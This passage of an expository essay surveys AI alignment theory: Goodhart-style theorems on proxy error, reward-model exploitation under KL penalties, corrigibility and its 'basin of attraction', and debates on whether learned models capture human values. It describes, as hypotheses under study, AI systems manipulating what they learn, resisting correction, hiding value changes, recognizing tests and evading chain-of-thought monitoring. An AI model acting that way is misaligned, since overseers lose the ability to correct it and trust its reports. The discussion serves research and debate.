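Cross and colleagues proved that errors of this kind are always possible. They represent the world as n numbers between 0 and 1, and human value as a continuous function of those numbers that also runs from 0 to 1. Researchers test an AI's value function by sampling states of the world, and accept it if it is unlikely enough to differ from human value by more than a set tolerance. Under their theorem, however strict the tolerance and the probability limit are, some function that passes the test is catastrophic, meaning that expected human value falls to its minimum as the AI's optimizing power increases without limit.

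One such function matches the true one except for a very thin spike at the state people like least, which makes the AI rank that state highest. The test almost never samples the spike, but a sufficiently strong optimizer selects it.

In a small example, two trains approach a junction whose switches have four possible settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the one worth 0 makes the trains crash. An AI that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash, although it is wrong about only one setting in four. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one bad setting becomes a tiny share of the total.

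The effect of the spike also depends on whether the optimizer is strong enough to find it. Suppose the spike covers one outcome in a billion. A test on a million random outcomes would miss it 99.9% of the time. An agent that picks the best of a thousand random options would have about a one in a million chance of landing on it, but an agent that picks the best of ten billion would find it almost every time. The value function is the same in each case, and it is practically perfect for the weaker agent.

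This shows only that such errors exist, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the function in their proof is not very natural, and that the most natural functions to pass a strict test would probably be well aligned. To estimate the danger, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible function. They suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so even this assumption gives no definite answer. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on sampled tests alone, but it gives no reason to expect a spike.

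### Light and heavy tails

Other results concern what happens on average when the error is random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy's score as the sum of true value and an error. It models optimization as selecting outcomes whose score is above a threshold, and stronger optimization as raising that threshold. The average outcome depends mostly on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

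Human heights have a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to 4 metres, both are probably quite tall. But if two strangers together earn $100 million a year, one of them probably earns almost all of it, because incomes have a heavy tail. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose outcomes are selected when their score exceeds a threshold, and the score is true value plus an independent error. If the error has a light enough tail, raising the threshold also raises the average true value of the selected outcomes, without limit if true value has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a much lighter one, a very high score is almost always due to a huge error. Raising the threshold then eventually brings average true value back toward what it would be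 without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The table shows the average true value of the outcomes that pass each threshold, for two kinds of error. In both cases, true value follows a standard bell curve with an average of 0. In the first, the error follows the same bell curve. In the second, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Score of at least | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
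|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A little selection helps by a similar amount with either error, but further selection destroys almost all of the gain when the error is heavy-tailed. Someone who tried only thresholds up to 3 might therefore think the two proxies were about equally good.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. True value returns to its ordinary level, so people gain nothing from the optimization but are no worse off. That outcome is much better than a future with nothing of value.

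Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to get high scores from it. They usually add a penalty for behaving differently from the original model, measured by KL divergence, hoping to keep the language model where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, this penalty isn't enough, because a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

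The model does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. With the tail in the table, if one answer in every 10,000 has an error above a million, the average score rises by at least 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, because the penalty depends on how often the model departs from its usual behaviour and only weakly on how strange the departures are.

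The paper also reports tests of two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores didn't find a way to raise the average score much at a low KL divergence. Using the best sequence found in 1% of answers would have raised the average by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and one of the tests was ambiguous.

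### When the error and the goal are linked

Light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't in practice. Other researchers had already found that true quality fell as optimization against reward models increased, which independent light-tailed errors can't explain.

The paper gives an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value, but stronger optimization still eventually stops improving true value. True value follows a standard bell curve. Scores are noisy for outcomes with a true value between −1 and 1 and exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors. The paper says that true value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises, but the limit seems to be 1, because the best of the mediocre outcomes need the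 smallest errors to reach a high score.

Optimization does harm only if large errors coincide with low true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that as the error's tail grows heavier than the goal's, optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful.

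Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, possibly correlated ones, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as people select for higher scores. If the variances of the goal and error are a and b and their covariance is c, then selecting for a very high score m gives an average goal of about

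m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, 80% of the score is true value. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a higher score means lower true value, even though neither tail is heavy. This can happen only if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high when the goal is low.

The other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Optimizing the score then pushes the goal towards its minimum. Oddly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how often large errors occur.

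Competition for resources could plausibly create such a link. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the robot raises its proxy score by taking resources from things the proxy omits, so the states with the most inflated scores are also the ones where people have lost most. But whether an actual AI's errors have this form is an empirical question that none of these theorems can settle.

### How much precision a goal needs

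In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain to be safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and does whatever scores best on the proxy. Their lower bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes that must be listed before one of them is likely to be achievable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

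The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the best uninformed goal scores about 0.001. If any given outcome is achievable one time in a million, the bound is about four million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel, which is far from prohibitive.

The main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation, but they show that a similar bound holds if an AI can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not between groups, and argue that the number of groups would still be very large. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and much of the dispute is about how well an AI can learn it.

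Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, applies under mild conditions. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than acting with no information. Optimizing a proxy with too little information leads to catastrophe if taken far enough, but optimizing it less strongly can be an improvement.

The precision a goal needs therefore depends on how hard an agent pursues it. At x litres, the proxy overstates the garden's value by x²/300 of the number of litres, which is 3% at 3 litres. To keep the overstatement to 3% at 30 litres, the designers would have to make the error a hundred times smaller at every point. They would need less extra precision if the error grew more slowly, and none if it stayed as small everywhere as Armstrong's W.

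Designers can respond by improving the goal or by limiting how far the agent pursues it before they check again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made up of the attributes people currently care about most increases true utility near the starting state, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. Once the world has moved further from that state, people have to give the robot a new proxy or stop it. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its goal.

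## The case that fragility lies in how values are conveyed

A faulty goal does much less harm if people can replace it whenever it starts to go wrong. On the process reading, the danger comes from conveying values to an AI by a method that doesn't let people replace the goal later.

This reading comes from a comment on *On the fragility of values*, the post in which Armstrong held that values are fragile while people are defining them and robust afterwards. The commenter went further, writing that value can't be fragile at all because "only processes can be fragile or robust", and gave the example of a twelve-digit telephone number. If you try to memorize the whole number before writing it down, you will probably get it wrong, because short-term memory holds only about five to nine items. Writing down each digit as you hear it is more reliable, and more reliable still if the other person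 can point out your mistakes, even though the number is just as long. The commenter concluded that people can convey any amount of information with enough error correction, and that the trouble with human values comes from trying to load all of them into an AI in advance.

Taken literally, the slogan is wrong, since a wine glass is fragile and isn't a process. A goal can also be fragile in the way the optimization reading describes, whether or not anyone could have corrected the error first. But the commenter's point is still important, because correction makes the error less likely to remain when the agent becomes powerful.

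The commenter blamed MIRI for the all-at-once approach and thought MIRI had chosen it to prove its software correct. A proof can also go wrong, because people make mistakes and proof-checking programs have bugs. The commenter preferred training, which involves constant correction and gives most children good enough ethics. The drawback is that developers can't learn a trained system's goals by reading its source code.

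This is only partly fair to MIRI, since Yudkowsky had recommended in 2011 that an AI learn from human values. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because children already share most of human nature with their parents, and a badly brought up child can't take over the world. The commenter's stronger point is that people get along without knowing each other's values exactly, partly because they can ask each other to stop doing something annoying.

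### Guessing with feedback

The telephone number from the geometric reading shows how much difference correction can make. A caller who guesses a whole ten-digit number, and learns only whether it was right, may have to try all ten billion. If someone says "right" or "wrong" after each digit, the caller needs at most ten tries per digit, or 100 in all, and 55 on average. At one try a minute, the longest possible search falls from about 19,000 years to less than two hours, although the target is still one number in ten billion.

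Better feedback makes the search even shorter. If the caller dials complete numbers and someone marks the correct digits each time, ten calls are enough. The caller dials all zeros, then all ones, and so on up to all eights. Any digit still unknown must be a nine, so the tenth call gets through.

For this to work with an AI, people must be able to give it feedback, which they can't do if it ignores them or they never see what it does. The feedback must also be accurate about each part of the goal, because "something is wrong" is nearly useless to someone with ten billion possibilities left. Finally, the feedback must arrive before a wrong guess does lasting damage.

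Some inaccuracy in people's answers is tolerable if an AI can repeat its questions. Suppose it has to get ten yes-or-no questions about human values right, and people's answers are wrong 10% of the time. If it asks each question once, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. If it asks each question five times and goes with the majority, that rises to about 92%. But the improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. If people have a blind spot about one of the questions, they will give the same wrong answer every time.

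Fragility can even make feedback more useful. A comment on *Human Minds are Fragile* argues that because a slightly faulty simulation of a person makes bad predictions, observations quickly rule out the faulty versions, which makes it easier to specify the person precisely. Similarly, if losing some value would have terrible effects, people might quickly notice that an AI lacked it. For example, they might notice that an AI lacked boredom if it spent an afternoon on the same joke. But the error has to show up while the stakes are low. The watering machine's error would not, because it is tiny in the range anyone has tested.

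### Methods that don't need a finished list

Several proposals would have an AI learn what people value, so that nobody has to write it down. The complexity of value is no objection to these proposals, because Arbital defines that complexity for an AI that can't learn anything more from humans once it is finished.

In value learning, the most direct of these methods, the AI treats what people say and do as evidence about what it should value. Arbital warns that this evidence may not be enough. If every example of a good life in the AI's data involves a conscious person, the data fit a rule that requires consciousness and a rule that omits it equally well, and more examples of the same kind won't help. An AI that noticed the ambiguity could settle it by asking one question, but it is difficult to get an AI to notice the ambiguities that matter.

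Learning also creates a conflict of interest, as Armstrong (2015) explained in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent that learns its values interactively already has some values while it is learning, and these can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns. Suppose an AI will build whatever a town asks for, and expects to earn 10 units of utility for a library but only 1 for a park, because parks are harder to build well. The AI would gain by persuading the town to ask for a library.

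Armstrong also presented an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. In the example, one could make the AI indifferent by adding 9 units to its score whenever the town asks for a park. It would then have no reason to influence the choice, but it also wouldn't have much reason to find out what the town really wanted.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an idea of Yudkowsky's, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on whatever they would agree about rather than on their present wishes. This makes the instruction much shorter, because the AI fills in the details. But it doesn't provide any feedback by itself. If the AI simply calculates the answer and acts on it, the designers have to get the rule for extrapolating right on the first try.

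The same applies to instructions such as "do what I mean". A commenter on *On the fragility of values* proposed that an AI should spend its first couple of years finding out who wrote its utility function, what they meant and what they forgot. It would realize that they had left out autonomy by accident, check this with its makers and change the function. Other commenters doubted that "what they really meant" has a clear meaning even for humans. They also asked how anyone would distinguish an AI that understood the question from one that only reported understanding it.

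Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, accepts that it is easier to train an AI to point at a person's values than to load all of them in advance, since the finished AI can work out for itself what they are and how they balance. He still thinks the indirect goals he considers are fragile and "probably lethal in practice". A pointer is short, but it has to point at the right thing, and whoever installs it needs a way to fix it if it doesn't.

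### Why corrigibility might be a broad target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for AI that defers to human correction in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseer find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it. People often use the word more narrowly, such as for an AI that doesn't resist its off switch.

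He gets this from what he calls an act-based agent, which considers the overseer's short-term preferences about what it should do next. One version estimates how happy the overseer would be with each possible action. If the overseer presses the off switch, such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need a special mechanism for this, and it doesn't have to conclude that shutting down is best for the world.

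The agent also doesn't need to understand human values very well. It can be wrong about art, justice and friendship and still predict that people don't want their robot to lie to them. If the agent is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, the agent should easily predict that the overseer would object. Christiano thinks recognizing a deception from a description of the plan is easier than inventing it. On this view, greater intelligence should make these predictions more accurate.

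Christiano's main claim is that a corrigible agent's remaining errors should shrink over time. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences tends to persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may have a distorted idea of what these are, but it knows that the overseer would want the distortion removed. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this correction happens a broad basin of attraction, by analogy with a valley where water flows to the bottom from wherever it starts. Designers therefore only need to get the agent close enough to start within the basin.

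A toy model shows how the basin could keep errors small. Suppose an AI's values are 20 units away from its overseer's. Each new version removes half the existing error but accidentally introduces 1 new unit. The error goes from 20 to 11, then 6.5, then 4.25, and after ten versions it is just over 2, though it never reaches zero. Without correction, the error after ten versions would be 30 and still growing.

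Now suppose the AI accepts correction only while its error is below 25. The error can start anywhere below that and end up near 2. But if one update accidentally adds 25 units, the AI leaves the basin, and from then on the error grows. The basin protects against many small mistakes, but not against one that removes the AI's willingness to accept correction.

Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would make it fall out of the basin, and writes that the task is to design AI systems so that the likely changes aren't among them. He adds that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, that corrigibility may fail in unfamiliar situations, as other learned behaviour can, so it isn't adequate protection against that kind of failure.

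Christiano also distinguishes this from deference that is only a means to an end. Suppose an AI has its own idea of the overseer's long-term values, and lets people correct it only because that usually serves those values. If its idea is slightly wrong, it will sometimes expect correction to make things worse, and will then resist. A small difference in values is therefore enough to turn it against the overseer. On his account, this kind of corrigibility is as fragile as any other slightly wrong goal.

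Carlsmith relies on a similar difference in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He agrees that even minor flaws in an AI might be a serious problem if people had to be happy to see its long-term goals optimized extremely hard. But he thinks people should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error. He is most confident of this for AI systems of intermediate capability. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are more worried than he is.

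### Keeping the wish to be corrected

All of this assumes that people can give an AI the wish to be corrected, and that the wish will last. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted both. He suspected that deference only seems easy to learn because people judge it from a human point of view. He also thought that people shouldn't rely on a principle of corrigibility unless it was simple enough to formalize and check. Otherwise, an AI that seemed corrigible while less intelligent than humans might apply the principle in extreme and unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent than them.

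Christiano replied that the AI would learn to reason under human supervision, step by step, and that corrigibility would be part of how it reasoned rather than an explicit principle it would consult and then reinterpret. If training does work this way, it would avoid the particular failure Yudkowsky described. In 2017 neither of them could test this on an AI capable enough to settle the question.

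Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, explains why the wish might not last. Yudkowsky's original idea was an AI that somehow understands that it may be flawed, so it accepts repairs and avoids drastic actions in case they result from its flaws. But a capable agent has to become confident about many things to do anything useful, and this one could never become confident enough in its own judgement to stop deferring. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic AI.

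Harms's plan, called Corrigibility as Singular Target, gives the AI a single final goal of empowering the people it serves without manipulating them. This removes the conflict between corrigibility and some other goal, such as curing cancer. Gillen objects that an AI built this way would lack the understanding that it may be flawed. When it and its makers design the next version together, it would refrain from making its own "improvements" only because the humans don't want them, so it would have a strong incentive to allow or encourage certain human mistakes. Harms relies on the ban on manipulation to prevent this, so the plan depends on getting that ban right.

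The difficulty matters a great deal to MIRI's view of alignment. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* uses it to answer people who ask how MIRI can be so confident about something that has never happened.

### Errors that pass the tests

Gillen's main objection is that correction can work well for a while and then stop before it reaches the most dangerous errors. He compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only in a lake. The early versions leak or handle badly, and you fix them until the ship passes every test. Then you have to promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake can't produce waves of that size, so you can't find out by running more lake tests. You need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and tests of how much stress each component can take.

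The AI faces its equivalent of the storm after it has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, learned a great deal and thought carefully about why it does what it does. Its makers tested it before it had done much of this. Gillen gives human examples of what might emerge. A person can have a desire that they never think about until it becomes achievable. Someone may behave well out of habit, then reflect and decide the habit isn't worth keeping. Or they may act to please an imagined parent, and get better at winning arguments with that parent, who never gets any wiser.

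This could mislead people. Suppose an AI has 100 errors, 90 of which tests can detect, and in each round its makers fix half of the detectable errors that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than one detectable error is left on average, so the AI looks nearly perfect, but it still has the ten errors that tests can't detect. The problem is worse if some repairs only suppress symptoms, which Gillen thinks is a particular danger in machine learning. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, and this doesn't show whether the underlying cause has gone. If a fifth of the repairs are like this, the AI will have about 18 more errors that tests can't detect.

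Arbital has a related warning about an AI that gives the right moral answers when there is no clear reason it would have learned them. It may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Further questions won't necessarily expose this, because a more capable AI will be better at recognizing tests.

Gillen considers several ways of improving the process. Researchers could learn to read the AI's internal workings or better predict the effects of training. They could also keep testing the AI as its abilities grow, and read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. He agrees that every problem found this way improves the odds, but he expects the improvement to level off quickly. An AI might not write down a desire it hasn't yet discovered, and it may be able to anticipate the consequences of writing something down. He concludes that this path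 is almost certain to fail.

That is a very strong conclusion to draw from his argument. Gillen reached it by imagining designs that would pass every test and go wrong later, and judging roughly how plausible each was. He acknowledges that this could overestimate the danger by rewarding people for thinking of far-fetched flaws, or underestimate it by missing the real ones. His own shipbuilder succeeds by being careful. Shipbuilders could also learn from wrecks, an advantage he doesn't mention. Whether people could learn from an AI's failures in the same way depends on how bad the first ones are.

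A commenter asked Gillen why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI starts to run into problems and reports them because it still wants help. Gillen agreed this was possible but thought most of his examples would happen too suddenly. He said people usually realize all at once that they no longer endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit after realizing this, and that people who lose their religion tend to go through stages of doubt. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy and compared the AI's makers to a pastor who tries to notice doubts and redirect them, which sometimes works.

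Much of the argument seems to depend on how an AI would lose its wish to be corrected. If the wish fades gradually and the AI reports the change, the basin may hold. But if the AI changes its mind in a single step, or has reason to hide the change, people may get no warning. Another commenter, once somewhat optimistic about the basin, now agreed that there isn't much of one, but still thought an AI of roughly human ability could be a real help before it discovered any conflict.

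### Mistakes the overseer makes

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that even a perfectly corrigible AI would correct its values towards those of its overseer, who might be wrong. He treats the overseer and the AI together as one agent with a distorted version of the overseer's real values. The overseer might give too much weight to the ideology of the day, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. They might also make innocent mistakes with new technology, such as choosing a change to their own mind that they can't judge beforehand.

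In the toy model, the AI ends up about 2 units from the overseer's view. If that view is 50 units from what the overseer would endorse after enough thought, the AI can still be more than 45 units off. More deference won't reduce this error, so the overseer's view has to improve in some other way.

Dai concludes that Christiano's argument needs a second basin, around people's true values, so that humans and AI together reach those values despite a bad start. But if this second basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly might also be able to start with an approximation and improve. The argument would then give less reason to prefer corrigibility. All this assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which not everyone accepts.

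One commenter on Dai's post thought the basin is probably wide in some directions and very narrow in others. People who reason well enough may be able to notice and fix their mistakes about particular values, but a mistake in how they reason could keep them from noticing any others. Another commenter thought corrigibility at least avoids making the overseer's present mistakes permanent. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear counterarguments could make those mistakes permanent anyway. He thought value learning might sometimes be safer, since people could examine what an AI had learned about their attitudes to changing their minds and might be alarmed by it.

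Correction could also lead to more than one outcome. Another commenter pointed out that a corrigible AI would help shape the society in which its future overseers grow up. Coherent extrapolated volition would work out how people's values might develop before acting on them, but with a corrigible AI, those values would develop over generations while the AI was already acting. Every step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time and still lead to a future that people today would reject, perhaps rightly.

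### How many mistakes people can afford

Some errors, such as extinction or an AI taking control and refusing further changes, prevent anyone from correcting later ones. People might also deliberately give up the power to correct an AI. A comment under *Corrigibility* describes an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could override it, the other couldn't rely on it, so neither can have the power to correct it. Someone suggested that a court might have that power instead, but people would then have to work out how to set up a court that both parties trust.

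Arbital draws a conclusion very close to the process reading. It says that, because one subtle mistake could be catastrophic, fragile values require ways of recovering from errors, and a highly intelligent AI must want to accept the repairs. Supporters of the process reading and many of their critics therefore agree about what an AI project needs but disagree about whether it is achievable. Gillen would be more optimistic about AI systems whose beliefs and desires people could read directly, and he hopes that engineers will notice the limits of testing in time to pause and develop such systems.

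The telephone number example can show why this disagreement matters. Suppose someone again says "right" or "wrong" after each digit, but every wrong digit might cause a disaster that ends the search. The table gives the chance of finding the whole number without a disaster. In the middle column, the caller knows nothing about the digits at first. In the last column, the caller's first guess at each digit is right 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, the caller guesses blindly among the other nine.

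| Risk of disaster from each wrong digit | Blind first guesses | Good first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 67% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

Every row uses the same phone number. If mistakes are nearly harmless, a caller who knows nothing will almost certainly get through. If every mistake is fatal, the caller can't use feedback and is back to one chance in ten billion.

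On the process reading, the difficulty of conveying human values depends heavily on how many attempts people can correct. That number depends on whether AI systems keep accepting correction, whether people can see what is wrong, and whether they can fix it faster than the AI gains influence. Anything that improves the first attempt also helps, because people then have fewer mistakes to survive. If each mistake carries a 10% risk, good first guesses raise the caller's chance of success from 1.4% to 67%.

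## The case that complex values can be learned

Good first guesses about human values may be easier to get than the telephone number analogy suggests, because machine learning already captures many things that nobody can write down. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). The usual examples of fragile value involve someone who lists what people care about and forgets an item, such as consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A learned model of faces is imperfect too, but she thought the faces it produced would usually still look very much like faces.

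Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took the comparison further. Human faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet systems that learn to imitate faces don't make that kind of error. Similarly, a system that learns human values from data may not leave out boredom or consciousness.

If she is right, some of the worst results for slightly wrong goals may not apply. In the ten-goods example, the AI ruined the future under the product rule because its goal gave the tenth good no weight. A learned goal that included all ten goods in slightly wrong proportions would do much less damage.

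The comparison between learning faces and learning values is weakest on the data, because there are no examples of good futures a thousand years from now to match the millions of photographs of faces. Errors are also harder to spot. Anyone can see at a glance that a face is missing a nose, but a person might need to live in a future society for years before noticing what it lacked.

### Sampling a face and maximizing one

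Nate Soares of MIRI replied that someone should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He was referring to a network that scores images by how much they resemble a face. The image with the highest possible score is usually not a face. When researchers search for the image that activates a network most strongly, they tend to get noise and nonsensical fine patterns. An AI that tried to maximize the future's score on a learned measure of goodness would be doing the same kind of search.

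Defenders of Grace answered that face generators don't work this way. The faces she linked to came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. After training, the user feeds random numbers to the generator and gets a typical face. One commenter set all the random inputs to zero, the most probable point, and got a normal face. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, also sample from a distribution. The monstrous images appear only if somebody searches for the image with the highest score.

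Soares's supporters said that this was the problem, because people will want powerful AI to find unusually good plans, not typical ones. One of them gave the example that the essay to which a language model assigns the highest probability is a single word, or the same word repeated if you correct for length. To get an excellent essay, you need a measure of quality that still works when something searches hard for high scores.

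Sampling and maximizing are two ends of a scale. A system can draw from typical outcomes while favouring those with high scores, so that the probability of an outcome x is proportional to

p(x) × e^(β × s(x))

Here p(x) is how often the system would produce x if it ignored scores, s(x) is the score of x, and β is how strongly the system favours high scores. Suppose one image in a million is a grotesque pattern that scores one point more than a face. The table shows how often the system produces such a pattern.

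| Strength of favouring (β) | Share of grotesque images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but its flaw hardly affects the result at β = 0 and almost entirely determines it at β = 20.

One of Grace's defenders reported that planning systems based on diffusion models already show this pattern. As you turn up the influence of the score, the plans score better but become less realistic. He thought designers could handle this by retraining the model of the world and the score together as the AI met new situations. His opponent doubted that staying close to the typical would be enough, because most good futures would probably look very strange to us today. The opponent predicted that if a diffusion model had seen every kind of image except faces, steering it with a face classifier would produce nightmarish images.

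Neither side refuted the other's main point. Another commenter noted that Grace was arguing about what learned models leave out, not whether a classifier can withstand an unlimited search, and that safety doesn't obviously require a classifier that can. Her argument seems to be good evidence against the specific worry that a model would forget a value. It is much weaker evidence about what happens at the extremes, since face generators succeed partly by avoiding them.

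### Whether the learned concept is the human one

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a related disagreement in a comment on the 2019 essay. He argued that people don't know how to measure whether two goals are close. Two futures that are close in a network's internal representation might be very different to a human. Value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance.

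Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at learning such measures. Simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be hopelessly fragile, yet trained systems do both well. One objection is adversarial examples, which are slight changes to a picture that can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Shah blamed these failures on poor data. He thought a system given many more images, along with touch, sound and interaction with objects, would learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

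Wentworth largely agreed about trees but didn't expect the result to carry over to values. He wanted some way to verify that a network and a person were using the same concept, and he compared himself to the engineer of the world's longest bridge, who would not go ahead just because earlier bridges had stood up. Shah said he was only predicting what would happen, not guaranteeing it, and both came to see this difference as their real disagreement. People can use a well-founded prediction to judge how worried to be, but it is a poor basis for giving a system power that they can't take back.

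### What Barnett claimed

In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could discuss moral questions sensibly. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this ability should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic about alignment. Many readers thought he was saying that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He denied this, and opened the post with a warning against this reading.

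His argument concerns value identification, the problem of producing a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI might understand perfectly well what people value but lie about it or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't solve the problem. The designers need judgements that they can see and could in principle use as another system's goal.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 came close to providing this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He thought that later models that accept images as well as text could serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that value identification was completely solved.

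He cited Soares to show that MIRI had considered this part hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory" and that extracting them safely from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also distinguished specifying an objective from making an AI pursue it, and said MIRI was concerned about both.

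MIRI's research agenda from the same period also supports part of the institute's defence. In it, MIRI stated that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals was not sufficient, because its designers also had to make it pursue them. The agenda's example was contraception, which people use even though they know what sex evolved for.

A commenter called Linch offered a summary that Barnett largely accepted. If someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line computer program could specify human values perfectly, they should have concluded that these values weren't so complex, though they would still have had to get an AI to pursue what the program described. By 2023, people had something like this program, but it was part of GPT-4 rather than 100 lines long, and it had the moral understanding of perhaps an 85th-percentile human rather than a perfect one.

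Barnett later added that his main point was not simplicity, but that developers now had an explicit representation of human values that was cheap to use. They could use it to give feedback while training other systems. Before that, they had to rely on crude proxies, such as distance from a burning building in the Outcome Pump story.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, it is theoretically straightforward to get something into an AI's predictions but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. He said that people who found the opposite view in his old essays had made a mistake somewhere and should start over.

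He also said that his argument from complexity was about putting values into an AI, and that critics missed this step when they took him to mean that an AI will have trouble predicting human wishes because they are complex. People have only a shaky method of putting anything into an AI's preferences, he argued, and this becomes harder and more dangerous when the preferences are complex. Small chances of error in each part add up, as in the earlier example of values with 1,000 parts. An AI's ability to list every part improves the odds only if its designers can use that knowledge to install those parts.

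The distinction between knowing and caring is older than language models. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than we do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the superintelligence might know exactly what Hibbard had meant but would have no reason to act on it if its values were about something else.

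This exchange is also evidence for Barnett. Hibbard wanted to train a recognizer beforehand and install it as the goal, rather than rely on a finished superintelligence to work out human values and adopt them. Yudkowsky expected the recognizer to capture something superficial. In *Magical Categories*, he wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of a category like "good" when no training data could fully mark them out. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that getting an AI to care about human values was the only part ever supposed to be difficult.

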